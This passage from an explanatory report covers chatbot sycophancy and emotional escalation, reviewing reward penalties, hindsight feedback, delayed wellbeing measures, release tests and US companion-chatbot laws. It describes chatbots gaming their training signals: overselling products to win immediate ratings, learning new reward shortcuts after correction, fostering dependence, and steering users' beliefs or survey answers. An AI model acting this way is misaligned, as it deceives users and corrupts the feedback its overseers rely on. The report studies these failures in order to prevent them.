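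The 20 rules mostly concerned irritating habits, such as asking several questions at once, giving unrequested lectures and restating the person's words at length. Without penalties, about 60% of replies began with "Okay" by the end of training. The rule closest to sycophancy was against telling people they had reached an important insight before they had said so themselves. No rule concerned strengthening an emotion. Psychologists probably gave little reward to replies that did this, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would catch such replies if upset users were rewarding them.

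The system might also miss harm to a small group. Each check covers replies to 16 messages. If 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chance that a check includes at least two of them is only about 4%. Over 40 checks, the chance that at least one does is about 80%, but the reviewing model would still have to detect the harm. A company could raise these chances by deliberately including a larger share of vulnerable users in each check.

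Penalties have an advantage over the filters that failed in Williams and colleagues' experiments because they lower the reward for bad replies, while the filters only removed those replies. However, a slightly indulgent reply that breaks no rule could still score higher than a neutral one.

Correcting the reward model once doesn't seem to be enough. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons targeting the discovered habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. The chatbot then learned mostly different shortcuts, and the quality of its conversations again rose and then fell. Training on conversations with up to four chatbot replies, instead of single replies, didn't prevent the decline either.

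### Asking again once the consequences are known

Another remedy is to change when people rate the system. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings collected within one session put too much weight on repairing the user's mood immediately. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and argues for training that considers people's long-term wellbeing, including their relationships and ability to think for themselves.

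The most developed version of this idea is hindsight feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a customer's needs, but the chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 90%. If a good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one −1, the customer expects a value of 0.8 and gives a high rating, although the true expected value is −0.6.

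In one method, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the user rates the chatbot after seeing it. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by making the product sound better than it is.

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on either immediate or hindsight ratings from simulated users, then tested them with 200 real people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a particular screen resolution, and asked the assistant about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

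| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company looking only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when a chatbot gives advice with a clear result. The participants weren't spending their own money, but they did experience how what they got differed from what the chatbot had told them.

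Emotional conversations are harder to simulate than product recommendations. A simulator can check whether a product has the required resolution, but it would have to guess how a person will feel the morning after resigning in anger, and whether they would have resigned anyway. It would probably detect the harm from losing a job more reliably than the harm from spending an evening getting angrier.

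The user may also change before giving a hindsight rating. In Carroll and colleagues' example, once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he would approve of the system that converted him whenever it asked. In the thumbs ratings that Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined, approval was low after actions that users often regretted but not after users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that this is a real problem. Hindsight ratings would therefore help with regretted actions but might reward lasting delusions.

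Collecting later ratings from real users avoids the need for a simulator. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation afterwards, and again when it detects a related event, such as an email confirming a trip they had discussed. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them a second time. Trust fell more often than it rose (p = 0.045), and participants mostly attributed this to checking the chatbot's claims, not to the passage of time.

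That is a tiny sample, and the researchers didn't use the ratings to train a chatbot. Their system covers relationship advice, but it relies on a visible event to prompt the second question. Someone who spends the night brooding over a chatbot's words may produce no such event. The extension also has to monitor the user's browsing, although it asks for consent before sharing that history with the researchers.

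### Why long-term satisfaction isn't the same as wellbeing

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't say how it would measure this. If the measure is whether users return, it could reward dependence, because dependent users return often.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that frequent use is a better sign of dependence than long sessions. Participants who considered themselves dependent reported using chatbots several times a day. Dependent and other users differed significantly in how much validation influenced their use, but not in the influence of the other 14 design features. One significant result out of 15 is weak evidence, and people who are already dependent may notice validation more. Still, the study is a reason not to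 assume that rewarding return visits instead of session length would solve the problem.

A better delayed measure would be a survey of whether people are glad they had the conversation, how they feel now and whether they did anything they regret. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using such measures as either rewards or limits on training. A limit is probably safer, because a chatbot trained to maximise a wellbeing score may learn to influence how people answer the questions. There is less to gain from doing this if the score only has to stay above a minimum.

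However, slow measures are too noisy to judge individual replies. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the difference in emotional health between friendly and cold chatbots was close to zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 people using each version. A trial that large is practical for comparing two versions before release, but not for scoring thousands of possible replies.

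### Using complaints and release tests instead

A company could stop training on satisfaction signals and use them only to find faults. When a user gave a thumbs-down, someone would read the conversation and decide whether the reply was faulty or was a fair correction that the user disliked. If engineers fixed whatever users disliked without making this distinction, they would still be optimizing the chatbot for user satisfaction, but manually.

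The release check that Han and colleagues recommend would block any chatbot whose predicted hearts fall, but it would let them rise. Over many releases, the chatbot could become more cheerful even if no one trained it on hearts. A large rise should also prompt an investigation. OpenAI's April update, for example, did well with the users who tried it, and that result alone should have led OpenAI to ask what they liked so much.

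In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These commitments address the mistake it had made, but a sycophancy test wouldn't necessarily detect whether a model mirrors or escalates users' emotions.

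A company could test for mirroring by comparing g in the old and new versions, using the calm, upset and furious messages described earlier. A test for escalation needs whole conversations, preferably with volunteers who rate their feelings before, during and after. To measure emotional reliance, researchers would have to follow people for weeks and ask whether they had trouble stopping or had withdrawn from others.

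Random samples of conversations would miss much of the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about ten. Even if the chatbot behaved well in all ten, its true rate of harmful replies to vulnerable people could plausibly be as high as 26%. Release tests therefore need many more conversations that show such signs, from simulated users or properly supported volunteers.

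If a company trains dozens of versions and keeps the one with the best score on a release test, it will tend to pick a version that happens to suit the test. If several versions pass and the company chooses the one with the most return visits, it is still selecting for engagement. A strict pass mark limits how much harm that selection can do but doesn't remove the pressure toward engagement.

### What the law requires

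By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Most also require reasonable measures to protect minors. These generally include preventing emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement, such as points for continued use.

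California and New York have since adopted stricter rules. The table gives the main provisions on engagement and emotion in California, New York and Washington.

| Law | What it requires for minors | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Regular reminders to take a break | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day; measures against excessive praise and encouraging emotional reliance | 1 July 2027 |
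| New York S. 9051-B | No flattery, emotional appeals or engagement that overrides safety guardrails | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship | 2027 |

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes California's break-reminder requirement, the only one of these rules already in force. Mayer Brown (2026), like Orrick a law firm, summarises Washington's rule.

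California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often. Parents can change the time limits.

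The limits would make very long sessions with children less valuable to a company, but the company would still benefit from return visits. It could also train a chatbot on adults' engagement and then offer the same model to children, as long as the company prevented the forbidden behaviour.

SB 1119 comes closest to requiring a release test. Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, and take measures to reduce them. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply. The law counts an update as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. A company might argue that giving a chatbot a warmer tone isn't a material change, even though a change in tone was part of the problem with GPT-4o.

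Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that New York's governor signed *S. 9051-B* on 28 October 2026. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. It would rule out at least one of the appeals in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, "Please don't leave, I need you!" It less clearly covers "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people chatting longest by making them curious. The bill also forbids unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A steady chatbot could acknowledge a child's distress, but it might not be allowed to ask later whether the child felt better.

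None of the provisions in the table specifies which signals a company may reward in training. New York's bill comes closest, but it bans "outputs that optimize user engagement" only when they override a chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could comply by changing the chatbot's instructions or blocking certain replies, while keeping the reward that encouraged them. The penalties might still discourage companies from using such a reward. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court there can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. California restricts how companies use personal information from children's chats, which might keep some of the children's reactions out of training data.

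These rules protect adults mainly when a company doesn't know their age. In New York, a company must treat users as minors until it has established that they are adults, and California requires most of the same protections for everyone if a company doesn't check ages. Once a company confirmed that a New York user was an adult, the state's ban on flattery would no longer apply, even to a conversation like Allan Brooks's.
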